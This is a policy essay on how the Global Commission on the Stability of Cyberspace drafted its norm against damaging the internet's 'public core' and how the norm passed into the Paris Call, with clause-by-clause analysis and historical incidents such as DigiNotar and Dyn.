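# Nongovernmental commissions and cyberspace norms: how the public core norm reached states, and what it implies for AI red lines

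## Cyberspace norms and the commission that proposed them

A norm of responsible behaviour in cyberspace is a shared expectation, usually without legal force, about what states and others should or should not do with computers and networks. Governments have been negotiating such norms at the United Nations for more than a decade. Companies, think tanks and panels of experts have also drafted norms and tried to persuade governments to adopt them. One such panel, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), worked from 2017 to 2019. In November 2017 it proposed that nobody should damage the "public core" of the internet, meaning the systems that route traffic, manage names and numbers, provide cryptographic security and physically carry the data. Versions of that norm later appeared in an international declaration, in European Union law and in UN reports.

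### Routing, names and certificates

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of numerical addresses it can reach, and they pass this on. Networks accept many of these announcements without checking them, so a false one, whether caused by a typing error or an attack, can send traffic through the wrong country or make a service unreachable.

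The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people use into the numeric addresses computers use. A computer queries a chain of servers, from the "root" to the server responsible for the name, and gets an address back. An attacker who tampers with that answer can send visitors to the attacker's own machine.

Certificates are the main guard against this. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation that browsers trust, that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the holder of a certain name. If a site cannot produce a matching one, the browser warns its user. (The guard has a hole in it. Issuers often check who holds a name by looking at its DNS records, so an attacker who has already taken over the records can often get a genuine certificate as well.)

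### What a norm is, and what a treaty is

Political scientists usually define a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Martha Finnemore, a political scientist who also advised the GCSC, used that definition in a 2017 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which she had first drafted for the commission's opening meeting. She emphasizes the word "collective". Announcing a sensible rule does not create a norm, because other people still have to accept the rule and agree that it applies to them. In her example, American officials said for years that states should not steal business secrets by hacking, but this did not become a norm until China, the United Kingdom and other G20 countries signed on.

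By that standard, most "cyber norms" are proposals for norms, as the public core norm was when the commission published it. Diplomats call both "norms," so it is easy to mistake a well-drafted proposal for an accepted norm.

A treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. A state that breaks a voluntary norm disappoints expectations and may lose standing or face criticism, but it has not broken a legal promise. Finnemore traces the enthusiasm for norms partly to doubts about treaties, which many governments and firms thought too slow for cyberspace. US officials also feared getting stuck with a bad text, and a political agreement needs no Senate vote. Firms and civil society groups can promote norms too, which gave an unofficial commission an opening.

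Norms and treaties differ less in practice than in law. Where no court can compel a state to comply, a ratified treaty may constrain it little more than a norm would. Finnemore points out, for example, that Saudi Arabia is a party to the international convention on discrimination against women.

### The UN norms of 2015 and the failure of 2017

*Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) dates the UN's involvement to 1998, when Russia proposed a treaty on cyber arms control. No such treaty followed, and from 2004 the UN worked instead through a series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs). A GGE is a small group of experts appointed by selected states. It meets in private and decides by consensus, so any member can block a report. The five permanent members of the Security Council always have a seat.

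Groups agreed reports in 2010 and 2013. In 2015 experts from 20 states, among them the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a list of 11 voluntary norms, which stands in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). Under eight of them, states should take some positive step:

- cooperate to make information and communications technology (ICT) more stable and secure
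- weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible
- exchange information and help each other prosecute criminal and terrorist use
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack
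- take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, and try to stop malicious tools from spreading
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies

The other three are norms of restraint. States should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, which handle incidents, or use such teams for malicious ends. A state also "should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity" that violates its obligations under international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure to serve the public.

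The United States had been promoting the infrastructure norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. On a strict reading, the norm forbids nothing that was lawful before, because it covers only acts that are already contrary to international law. The 2015 report likewise states that voluntary norms in general do not restrict conduct that international law allows, but give other states a standard by which to "assess the activities and intentions of States".

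The experts also let each state decide which infrastructure it considers critical. Most people think of power stations, banks and telephone networks. It was unclear whether "critical infrastructure" also covered the shared infrastructure of the internet, which belongs to no single state, and the GCSC later gave that gap as a reason for a separate norm.

The 2015 list got about as much backing as a non-binding text can get. The General Assembly endorsed the report by consensus and called on member states to be guided by it, according to Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2020).

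The next group was larger, with 25 states. It met four times between August 2016 and June 2017 and went through several drafts, one of them on the last day of the final meeting. According to the Secretary-General's note, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2017), "No consensus was reached on a final report."

The quarrel was about law. The American expert, Markoff (2017), said in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* that she had wanted clear statements on how the law of armed conflict, the right of self-defence, and the law of state responsibility apply to cyber operations. The last of these includes countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, such as hacking back, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law.

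Cuba objected openly, and Russia and China reportedly objected too. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) quotes the Cuban expert's complaint that applying the law of armed conflict "would legitimize a scenario of war and military actions". The article rejects this as a political objection presented as a legal one, since the law of armed conflict governs how a war is fought whether or not anyone was entitled to start it. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia and China objected because they feared that Washington would use the language to justify retaliation.

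The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* gives two conflicting accounts of how close the experts came to agreement. In one, participants had settled about 95 percent of the text before Cuba refused at the last moment, while in the other, the collapse was inevitable. Neither account attributes the collapse to the norms. Markoff, who had good reason to be disappointed with the outcome, still credited the group with progress on norms.

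In the summer of 2017 the 11 norms still stood, but for about two years no UN group worked on new ones. The General Assembly eventually set up two rival bodies: a new GGE, sponsored by the United States, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), sponsored by Russia and open to any member state. By the time the OEWG began meeting in June 2019, the GCSC had published all its proposed norms.

The talks now have a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, for what UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls "State-led discussions". Its first substantive plenary, in July 2026, discussed voluntary norms on the second day. Non-state participants still have trouble gaining access. A meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records objections to the accreditation of several of them.

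### The commission

Plans for the GCSC predate the 2017 failure, so it was not a response to it. The Dutch foreign minister, Bert Koenders, had announced his government's support for such a body at the Munich Security Conference a year before the commission's launch, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (2016). Koenders wanted to include the private sector and the technical community in the discussion of norms.

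The idea for the commission grew out of a 2015 government conference on cyberspace in The Hague, for which a Dutch think tank, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, had organised a preparatory session. The centre then recruited funders and a partner, the EastWest Institute, a conflict-prevention non-profit, and the two organisations formed the commission's secretariat. The Brandt, Palme and Brundtland commissions had earlier used the same format to address development, disarmament and the environment, and a commission under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt had more recently applied it to internet governance.

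The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (2017) announced its launch in Munich on 18 February 2017, four months before the GGE broke down. Its chair was Marina Kaljurand, a former foreign minister of Estonia. The co-chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. After Kaljurand stepped down, Chertoff and Reddy led the commission until it ended.

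*Advancing Cyberstability* (2019), the final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, lists 28 members from 16 countries. Nine were American, three Dutch, two Chinese and one Russian. The members included former ministers and security officials, academics such as Joseph Nye, and engineers such as Olaf Kolkman of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes open internet standards.

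The commissioners served as individuals, but at least two had also worked with the GGE. Kaljurand, the chair, was Estonia's expert in the GGE during the commission's first four months. James Lewis had been a consultant to the 2015 GGE.

The commissioners met alongside conferences of diplomats, hackers or network operators, in cities from Las Vegas to Addis Ababa. They issued the public core norm in New Delhi in November 2017, a norm on elections in Bratislava in May 2018, and a further package of norms in Singapore that November. They drew on more than 20 commissioned studies. They published their final report, which contained eight norms, at the Paris Peace Forum on 12 November 2019. The commission closed in December 2021 after a last series of papers, according to The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*.

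The commission's original funders were the Dutch foreign ministry, Microsoft and the Internet Society. The French foreign ministry, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Afilias, a company that runs internet domains, joined them as "partners". The foreign ministries of Switzerland and Estonia, Japan's communications ministry and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, are listed a tier lower as "sponsors". The final report does not list the amounts they contributed.

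Some of the commission's money came from organisations whose staff served as commissioners. Kolkman was the Internet Society's chief internet technology officer, and Scott Charney was a Microsoft vice-president at the time of the launch. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (2020), the officials who launched its final report in Paris came from the Netherlands, France and Singapore, which Ruhl and colleagues identify as the chief state funders.

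Ruhl and colleagues warned that Western funding could lead some to discount the commission's norms as serving "a liberal democratic vision of cyberspace". That worry seems fair, but the same ties meant that some governments had already invested in the commission's success, an advantage most expert panels lack. The commission had no formal authority, so it could have an effect only if other bodies decided to use its text.

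### Four degrees of adoption

"Adoption" can mean at least four things for a norm like this one.

- **Endorsed in a declaration.** States or others sign a non-binding text that includes the norm. By January 2020, 76 countries had signed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French-led declaration with a principle on the public core.
- **Written into law.** A legislature puts the norm, or its central term, into a binding act, as the European Union did when it mentioned the public core in its Cybersecurity Act of 2019.
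- **Absorbed into a UN consensus text.** Every state in the negotiation accepts some version of it. The infrastructure norm that Washington had promoted reached this point in the 2015 GGE report.
- **Observed in practice.** States behave as the norm says they should. Ruhl and colleagues suggest that states do seem to refrain from corrupting financial data.

A norm can reach one of these without the others. Twenty states agreed to the infrastructure norm by consensus, and the General Assembly endorsed it, but Russia reportedly still launched a cyber attack on Ukrainian critical infrastructure after the report. Ruhl and colleagues call observance of that norm "tenuous". They could say little more because states keep their cyber operations secret. Observance is harder to measure than formal support, since an absence of known attacks may mean only that nobody has found them.

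## How the commission drafted the norm on the public core

The idea that the internet's shared machinery deserves protection predates the commission, which also borrowed some of the norm's wording. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Statement on the Interpretation of the Norm on Non-Interference with the Public Core* (2021), a clarification issued four years after the norm, credits a 2006 charter of internet users' rights and a 2015 Dutch policy report.

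### From a users' charter to a "neutral zone"

The charter came from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups. APC says its members and partners first drafted it at workshops in 2001 and 2002. In November 2006 they added a section on who should run the internet. The charter describes the internet as "a global public infrastructure" and a "global public good", phrases that APC (2005) had already presented to a UN summit on the information society. It also mentions "the protocols at the core of the internet", but only to say that their specifications must stay free for anyone to use.

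The vocabulary existed by 2006, but there was no rule against attacking anything. The charter lists rights, and the threats it names are national intranets, content filtering and surveillance.

The rule came nine years later, in a report for the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government. Broeders (2015), in *The public core of the Internet*, distinguished governance *of* the internet, which keeps the common system working, from governance *using* the internet, in which a state uses that system for some other purpose. For example, a government might interfere with the DNS to enforce copyright, or an intelligence agency might secretly weaken an encryption standard or conceal a software flaw in order to exploit it. In each case the state benefits while all users share the harm. Broeders thought the damage so far had been mostly incidental, but feared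 what would happen as dozens more states acquired the same skills.

He proposed making the internet's main protocols a "neutral zone" in which governments may not interfere for their national interests. He advised against starting with a treaty, because multilateral bargaining tends to end in the lowest common denominator. He argued that small states should take the lead, since large ones often profit from unclear rules. As a precedent he cited Ireland, whose proposal at the UN began the process that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also avoided proposing a rule about spying itself, because states would reject it on grounds of sovereignty. A rule about the core would still limit their agencies indirectly.

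The council presented the report on 31 March 2015 to Bert Koenders, the foreign minister who later backed the commission. *Defining the protection of 'the public core of the internet'* (2017), which Broeders wrote for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes how others then took up the idea. In 2016 the Internet Society adopted the phrase "public core", and the Bildt commission urged UN members not to use cyber weapons against the internet's core infrastructure. In 2017 the Dutch government made protecting the core a cornerstone of its international cyber strategy.

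A workshop in The Hague on 11 July 2016 mattered more for the wording. The Dutch foreign ministry had invited engineers and non-governmental organisations from various countries to help it prepare for the 2016–17 GGE. The participants defined protection of the public core as protecting the "general availability and integrity" of the internet's core forwarding and naming functions. The norm the commission published sixteen months later uses the same phrase, with "or" instead of "and". The Netherlands proposed such a norm to the GGE, which then ended without a report.

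By then Broeders had spent two years defending the concept against two objections. The first was that there is no global core to protect, because every cable and server sits on some state's territory and under its laws. Broeders answered that protocols have no territory, and that states already limit what they do with shared physical resources. The Rhine, for example, runs through sovereign countries that have bound themselves by treaty to protect it, because poison dumped upstream ends up downstream. The second objection, which is harder to answer, was that a state that holds back while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. Broeders replied that unrestrained competition also makes states less secure, since each one's preparations alarm the rest and cyber conflicts escalate easily. That is a reason for all states to hold back, but a much weaker reason for any one state to go first.

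### Research, hearings and consultation in 2017

The commission held its first full meeting in Tallinn in June 2017, the month the GGE failed, and put the public core at the top of its research agenda. Nextgov's *International Group Aims to Protect the Core of the Public Internet* (2017) reported that the commissioners wanted researchers to map what should be off limits to intelligence services and other groups. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, the commissioners chose the winning proposals in Las Vegas in July. The commission paid for seven papers and published them as *Briefings from the Research Advisory Group* (2017). Two dealt directly with the core, one by Joanna Kulesza and Rolf Weber, of the universities of Lodz and Zürich, and the other by three researchers at the Federal University of Technology in Minna, Nigeria.

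The commissioners split the drafting between two working groups, one to decide what the norm should forbid and the other to decide what it should protect. Commissioner Bill Woodcock chaired the second group. He also worked for Packet Clearing House, which supported the commission and had long urged governments to limit cyber attacks on civilian networks. A week before the New Delhi meeting, he asked the readers of a network engineers' mailing list to fill in a survey on which infrastructure deserved protection (Woodcock, 2017, *GCSC critical infrastructure protection questions*). He told them that the effort had been "floundering" at the UN until he and his colleagues moved it to the commission, and that the idea was popular "everywhere except the US, Russia, and China".

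The hearings took place in a New Delhi hotel on 21 November. The draft agenda, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Cyberstability Hearings* (2017), set aside an hour for opening remarks, a briefing and a discussion with governments on the commission's advisory board. In the next hour, Kulesza and Oluwafemi Osho, one of the Minna researchers, were to speak for ten minutes each about the public core and take questions from the commissioners. The chair could then open the floor to comments on the norm. Registered participants would get copies of the draft norm at the door.

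The commission published the norm that same day, so any influence the researchers had must have come mostly from their written papers. A diplomat who first saw the draft on arrival had a few hours at most to object. The commission allowed more time for comment on later texts. The final report of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace gives dates for two rounds of written public comment, both more than a year after New Delhi. One was on the norms the commission issued in Singapore and the other on its definition of stability.

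Even so, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called the process "relatively thoughtful, inclusive, and balanced". It was comparing the commission with the intergovernmental conference next door, where officials had written the conclusions almost entirely in private and Indian civil society groups had been unable to register. The conference set a low standard, and EFF disclosed that one of its board members, Jonathan Zittrain, was a commissioner.

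Some of the discussion with governments came only after publication. In June 2019, for example, the commission met the governmental committee of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system. The plan in ICANN GAC's *Meeting with the GCSC* (2019) allowed eight minutes to present the public core norm and the Singapore norms, and fifteen for questions.

### The norm, clause by clause

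The norm is a single sentence in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Call to Protect the Public Core of the Internet* (2017). Under it, "state and non-state actors" should not "conduct or knowingly allow" anything that "intentionally and substantially damages" the public core's "general availability or integrity". The sentence opens with the qualification "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" and closes by linking such damage to the stability of cyberspace. According to a footnote, voluntary norms can over time "crystallize into international law".

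The norm addresses "state and non-state actors", which covers everyone, whereas the 11 norms of 2015 address only states. The commission conceded in its final report that norms will not deter criminals who are undeterred by governments. It was thinking of cases the law does not address, such as a company that wants to hack back at its attacker.

"Conduct or knowingly allow" covers an actor's own operations and those it tolerates. A government violates the norm if it knows a group on its territory is attacking the core and does nothing, even if it gave the group no help. The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure is narrower on this point because it covers only a state that conducts or "knowingly supports" an attack. A government that does not know about an attack does not violate the public core norm, which does not require it to find out.

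The norm forbids only acts that "intentionally and substantially" damage the public core. It therefore permits accidental or careless damage, however severe, and deliberate damage that is small. Both words are open to interpretation. "Intentionally" could mean that the attacker must intend the damage itself, or only the act that caused it. Under the first reading, an attacker who aims at one target and foresees that part of the core will also be damaged has arguably not broken the norm. For "substantially", the commission set no figure for users affected, hours lost or countries involved.

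The commission did explain "general availability" in its final report, as meaning that the conduct has "a substantial impact on the general population". States that support the norm may still carry out activities "more limited in purpose and scope" that have no such impact. They could therefore take one ministry's website offline and, presumably, redirect one suspect's traffic. The explanation leaves open whether the general population is the world's or a single country's, which matters a good deal for a government that cuts off its own citizens.

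The norm permits some kinds of espionage, mostly because it does not protect confidentiality. Security engineers usually want a system to work when needed (availability), to be free from tampering (integrity), and to keep its contents from outsiders (confidentiality). Broeders listed all three in 2015, but the 2016 workshop and then the commission kept only availability and integrity. An agency that taps an undersea cable and copies and reads everything on it, without slowing or altering the traffic, therefore does nothing the norm forbids. Neither the norm nor the commission's explanation of it mentions espionage by name. The case is different for an agency that secretly weakens an encryption standard in order to spy, because this damages the integrity of something everyone uses, and the commission's later definition of the core expressly includes standards.

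The "therefore" in the closing phrase, "and therefore the stability of cyberspace", suggests that substantial damage to the core counts as damage to stability, and that the phrase does not add a separate condition.

The commission changed the wording once, in its final report of 2019. It replaced "should not conduct or" with "should neither conduct nor", which does not affect the meaning. It also dropped the opening phrase, "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations", which may have mattered more. In legal drafting, such a phrase leaves existing rights as they were. Here those would include the rights to self-defence and countermeasures. The GGE had broken down over these rights five months before New Delhi, and the phrase kept the commission out of that dispute. It also allowed a government that damaged the core while exercising what it considered a legal right to argue that the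 norm, on its own terms, did not affect that right.

Without the phrase, the sentence is closer to absolute and less like the 2015 infrastructure norm, which covers only acts that already violate international law. The omission can have changed little legally, because a voluntary norm cannot take away a right with or without a disclaimer. But a state that retaliated against an enemy's routing system would now need arguments from outside the text to defend itself politically.

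### What counts as the core

In New Delhi the commission barely defined the public core that the norm was meant to protect. A footnote gave routing, the domain name system, "certificates and trust" and communications cables as examples. EFF found this "a little vague". Kolkman (2017), in *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, granted that such critics "have a point", but wrote that the commissioners understood one another well enough and meant to include intangible things, such as the state of the global routing table, as well as equipment.

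A fuller answer followed in Bratislava in May 2018, in the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Definition of the Public Core, to Which the Norm Applies* (2018). It rests on the survey that Woodcock's group had run. Respondents scored types of infrastructure from zero, "unworthy of special protection", to ten, "essential to include in the protected class". Every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01, and the commission "accordingly" defined the core as four broad groups of things:

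- **Packet routing and forwarding.** This group takes in the equipment, facilities, information and protocols that carry data from source to destination. It includes the exchange points where networks swap traffic, the main routers of large networks, and the systems that check whether routes are genuine or defend the network against abuse. The design, production and supply chain of the equipment also count, as do the routing protocols and the work of developing, standardising and maintaining them.
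- **Naming and numbering systems.** These include the registries, name servers and records of the DNS, and DNSSEC, a system of signatures that exposes tampering with those records. The commission added the public "whois" directories for most top-level domains (though not the military one), the large public servers that look up names for users, and the bodies that allocate internet addresses. The protocols and the integrity of the standards process appear here too.
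- **Cryptographic mechanisms of security and identity.** Here the commission put the keys that authenticate users and devices and secure their transactions, along with everything needed to make, distribute, use and retire those keys. It named certificate authorities, the mechanisms for revoking certificates, the public logs that record them, PGP key servers (which hand out keys for encrypted email), DANE (which ties keys to DNS records), password managers, and the systems that let people log in while roaming. Cryptographic standards and the supply chain of cryptographic equipment are also on the list.
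- **Physical transmission media.** These are fibre and copper cables that serve the public, on land and under the sea, with their landing stations, data centres and signal equipment. Cables that serve only the customers of individual companies do not count.

The survey is weak support for all this. Woodcock had posted the link on a public mailing list and told readers it would take a couple of minutes, so the "experts" included anyone on the list who chose to answer. The definition gives neither the number of respondents nor the score of any category. Every category scored above the midpoint, so the scores could not show which ones to leave out of the core. Network operators were saying that networks deserve protection, but Broeders had asked how little the core could contain and still keep the internet working.

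His reason for asking was political. The smaller the core, he argued, the more governments would agree to leave it alone. He saw no need for a precise boundary either. The 2015 GGE had agreed to protect "critical infrastructure" without defining it, and he thought that getting the concept into diplomacy might at first be "more important than its precise demarcation". The 2016 workshop had kept to forwarding and naming. The commission added cryptography and cables, and by 2019 also wireless and broadcast transmission, the protocol that keeps computers' clocks in step, data centres as a group of their own, and software used "by large portions of the Internet-using public". (In its 2021 clarification it counted four groups again.)

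The long list makes the norm more specific for anyone who wants to claim protection. A certificate authority or the operator of an exchange point can find itself on the list, which is more than the 2015 norm on critical infrastructure offers. But the list hardly helps someone who needs to know what is still allowed, because each of its four groups opens with the words "include, but are not limited to", and the document ends with a warning that the definition "may be broadened in the future". A military lawyer who cannot find a system on the list therefore cannot tell whether it is protected, unless it is one of the few things expressly excluded, such as private cables.

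The breadth of the definition also makes the threshold clause more important. If the core were only the root servers and the main routing protocols, almost any deliberate damage to it would be substantial. Once the core includes password managers and popular software, states routinely attack parts of it, and only the words "substantially" and "general" separate the forbidden attacks from the rest. The definition therefore lengthened the list of what the norm protects and, if anything, made the prohibition vaguer. The commission knew about the trade-off, and observed in its final report that very precise norms make consensus hard and leave gaps, while very vague ones give no guidance. It kept the list out of the norm's text, so a government could accept the norm without taking a position on password managers.

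### The text applied to four incidents

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's press release for the New Delhi text gave examples of the drafters' concerns: incidents affecting the domain name system, a forged certificate for validating software, and corrupted certificate authorities. Three of the four incidents below happened before the norm existed, so they can be used to test its wording but not whether anyone complied with it. All four involve something on the commission's list.

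| Incident | Intended damage? | Substantial and general? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan and YouTube, 2008 | Not outside Pakistan | Arguable | No |
| Dyn, 2016 | Depends on the reading | Yes | Depends on the reading |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| DNSpionage, 2018 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

In February 2008 the Pakistani government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did so by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement was meant only for networks inside the country, but it leaked to a provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on, and for about two hours much of the world could not reach the site. Nobody intended the worldwide failure, so it does not meet the norm's condition that damage be done "intentionally", whether or not two hours without one very popular site is "substantial" damage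 to the core. Had Pakistan Telecom or the Hong Kong provider understood what was happening and left the route in place, they would have been "knowingly" allowing it, and the size of the damage would have mattered. The order to block YouTube at home was deliberate and is a clear case of what Broeders called governance using the internet, but the norm does not obviously cover it, since a block on one website leaves the core generally available.

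Dyn was an American company that ran name servers for many large websites. In October 2016 attackers flooded it with traffic from a botnet of hijacked devices, including cameras and video recorders. Twitter, Netflix and other sites became hard or impossible to reach for hours, mainly in North America and Europe. Name servers are on the list, and an outage on that scale surely affects the general population. But US prosecutors, who secured a guilty plea in 2020, said the attackers had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The attackers broke the norm if "intentionally" applies to the attack, but not if it applies to the general damage, because they meant to hurt only one gaming service. The same doubt would arise if a military command attacked an enemy ministry's name servers at a provider that also served half a continent.

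The 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, comes closest to a clear breach. An intruder used the company's systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domain. Somebody then used that certificate to intercept the traffic of a large number of people, most of them in Iran. The purpose seems to have been surveillance, which the norm does not forbid, but the method was forgery, which affects integrity, and issuing so many false certificates must have been deliberate. The damage also seems substantial. Browsers trusted DigiNotar to vouch for any site in the world, so its certificates could deceive almost any user whose traffic an attacker could redirect. When browser makers withdrew that trust, they also caused problems for Dutch government websites that relied on the company. The remaining objection is that the actual victims were mostly in one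 country, so the damage was not "general", a reading that the commission's explanation neither confirms nor rules out.

The campaign that security researchers named DNSpionage came to light in November 2018, a year after the norm. The attackers changed the DNS records of selected organisations, chiefly government bodies and companies in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates, so that traffic to those organisations' systems passed through the attackers' machines first. This tampering met the norm's "intentionally" condition but not its "substantially" condition, because DNS kept working for everyone else. It looks very much like the activity "limited in purpose and scope" that the final report permits.

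The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace seems to have thought otherwise, at least by 2021. Its clarification listed DNSpionage first among historic cases in which "the norm may be applied". It called these cases examples of "potential disruptions", so the commissioners may have meant only that this kind of tampering could one day do general damage. If they meant that DNSpionage broke the norm, they were setting a lower threshold for "substantially" than they had in 2019, and a government that relied on the final report when planning a similar operation would have wrongly concluded that the norm allowed it.

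## How the norm entered the Paris Call

A year after New Delhi, most of the commission's sentence reappeared in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French declaration that states, companies and civil society groups can all sign. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Call on 12 November 2018 at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on how the internet is run. That year's meeting was in Paris, alongside the first Paris Peace Forum, which Macron had established. The second of the Call's nine principles concerns the public core.

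### What supporters sign

The French Foreign Ministry published the text, which begins with statements of shared belief. One is that international law, including the UN Charter "in its entirety" and the law of armed conflict, applies to states' use of ICT. The GGE had broken down over the law of armed conflict the year before. Another is that the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is "a key tool". Russia, China and India had not joined that Council of Europe treaty.

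In the operative part, supporters "affirm our willingness to work together, in the existing fora" on measures with nine aims. The measures are meant to protect people and critical infrastructure from serious harm, protect the public core, resist foreign interference in elections, prevent the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, slow the spread of malicious tools, make digital products more secure, improve cyber hygiene (routine precautions such as updating software), stop private actors from hacking back, and promote norms of responsible behaviour.

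Taken literally, the Call's wording has supporters promise to be willing to cooperate. The Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace* (Paris Call, 2021), describes a stronger commitment, to "adopt responsible behaviour". Supporters sign by filling in an online form. The French government's questions and answers from the launch, *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018), called the text a "political declaration" and ruled out any "complex system or bureaucracy" to monitor its results. Officials planned only to meet the supporters again a year later to take stock.

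### From restraint to prevention

The Paris Call's principle on the public core repeats eighteen consecutive words of the commission's norm, from "activity" to "Internet". The two texts differ only before and after those words.

| Element | GCSC, 2017 | Paris Call, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" | None |
| Who should act | "state and non-state actors" | All supporters |
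| What they should do | "should not conduct or knowingly allow" | "Prevent" |
| Threshold clause | "intentionally and substantially" | The same |
| What is protected | "general availability or integrity of the public core" | The same |
| Link to stability | "and therefore the stability of cyberspace" | None |

The important change is in the verb. The commission had written a norm of restraint, under which governments must not damage the core themselves. Under the Call, supporters are meant to prevent damage, which suggests that the attacker is somebody else. A signatory that attacked the core could hardly claim to be preventing such attacks, so the Call still implies restraint but does not state it. That is a loss, because Broeders had conceived the rule in 2015 as a limit on governments.

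In another way, "prevent" is more demanding, because a government that has promised to help prevent attacks ought to be looking for them, which the commission's norm does not require. The French drafters may have intended neither effect. All nine principles complete the phrase "in order to", so each had to begin with an action verb, and "should not" would not have fitted.

The Call omits the reservation about rights and obligations, which brings it closer to the text the commission adopted a year later. It also does not define the public core. Six months earlier, in Bratislava, the commission had published a long list of what the core includes, but supporters of the Call endorsed "public core" without that list and could go on disagreeing about what the term covered.

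### How the wording reached Paris

The principle almost certainly came from the commission, since the two texts share wording, and the Paris Call's page on its principles describes the commission's proposal as the most notable of its kind. It is less clear who brought the principle into the French text. The official account from the launch describes the Call as the result of consultations with other governments, "first and foremost European ones", and with companies and NGOs, but does not mention the commission.

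The norm could have reached the Paris Call through several channels. The French foreign ministry helped fund the commission. One commissioner, Frédérick Douzet, was French, as was Hugo Zylberberg, one of the five chairs of its research advisory group. ICANN's *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*, the briefing papers for the commission's June 2019 meeting with governments, lists both. In the same papers, the commission wrote that it had advocated the norm "at government, corporate and civil society headquarters" since publishing it. The Dutch government, which had built its cyber strategy around the public core, was an obvious European partner for France to consult. Or a French official may have copied a sentence that had been public for a year. These links show that the commission had access to French officials, but not that any particular conversation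 produced the principle.

The norms that the commission issued in Singapore that same November do not settle the question either. Three of the six cover subjects that are also in the Call: secure products, cyber hygiene and attacks by private actors. France must have begun its consultations before the Singapore package came out, so either the commission's drafts were circulating early or both bodies drew on older proposals. In its briefing, the commission acknowledges earlier norms from Microsoft and the Internet Society. Older proposals seem the more likely source because the wording of the two texts differs. The commission wanted states to pass laws ensuring "basic cyber hygiene", while the Call supports "an advanced cyber hygiene for all actors". The commission would bar non-state actors from all offensive cyber operations, but the Call mentions only hacking back.

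The commission's appearance at the Paris Peace Forum in 2019 cannot explain the Call, which came earlier. According to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, helped launch its final report there, so the French government was by then willing to associate publicly with the commission.

The commission has given two different counts of how many of its norms the Paris Call included. Four days after the launch, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) announced that the commission was among the early supporters and that the Call included six of its norms. It named only five: the public core, elections, secure products, cyber hygiene and hacking back. Seven months later, the commission's briefing for ICANN put the number at "5 out of 8".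 The sixth may have been the norm against tampering with products, since the Call mentions supply chains, or the one on disclosing software flaws, which the Call encourages in its preamble. The Call covers the subjects of all these norms but shares wording with only one.

Latha Reddy, co-chair of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, later cited the Call as clear evidence of success, and the Commission described the concept of the public core as "fully integrated" in the Call in its 2021 clarification. The Call fully integrated the phrase and the threshold clause, but not the definition or the instruction to refrain.

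### Who signed and who stayed out

The Call attracted supporters quickly and then almost stopped growing. The table draws on the World Economic Forum (2018), EU Reporter's *#Huawei joins #ParisCall for trust and security in #Cyberspace*, the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, and the Call's website. The World Economic Forum joined the Call on its first day, and the German Marshall Fund produced its policy brief with Microsoft.

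| Date | States | Other public authorities | Civil society and other organisations | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2018 | EU members and at least 8 others | – | 60 | 150 | World Economic Forum |
| 2019 | 67 | – | 139 | 358 | EU Reporter |
| February 2021 | 79 | 33 | 374 | 688 | German Marshall Fund |
| November 2021 | 81 | 36 | 390 | 706 | Paris Call |

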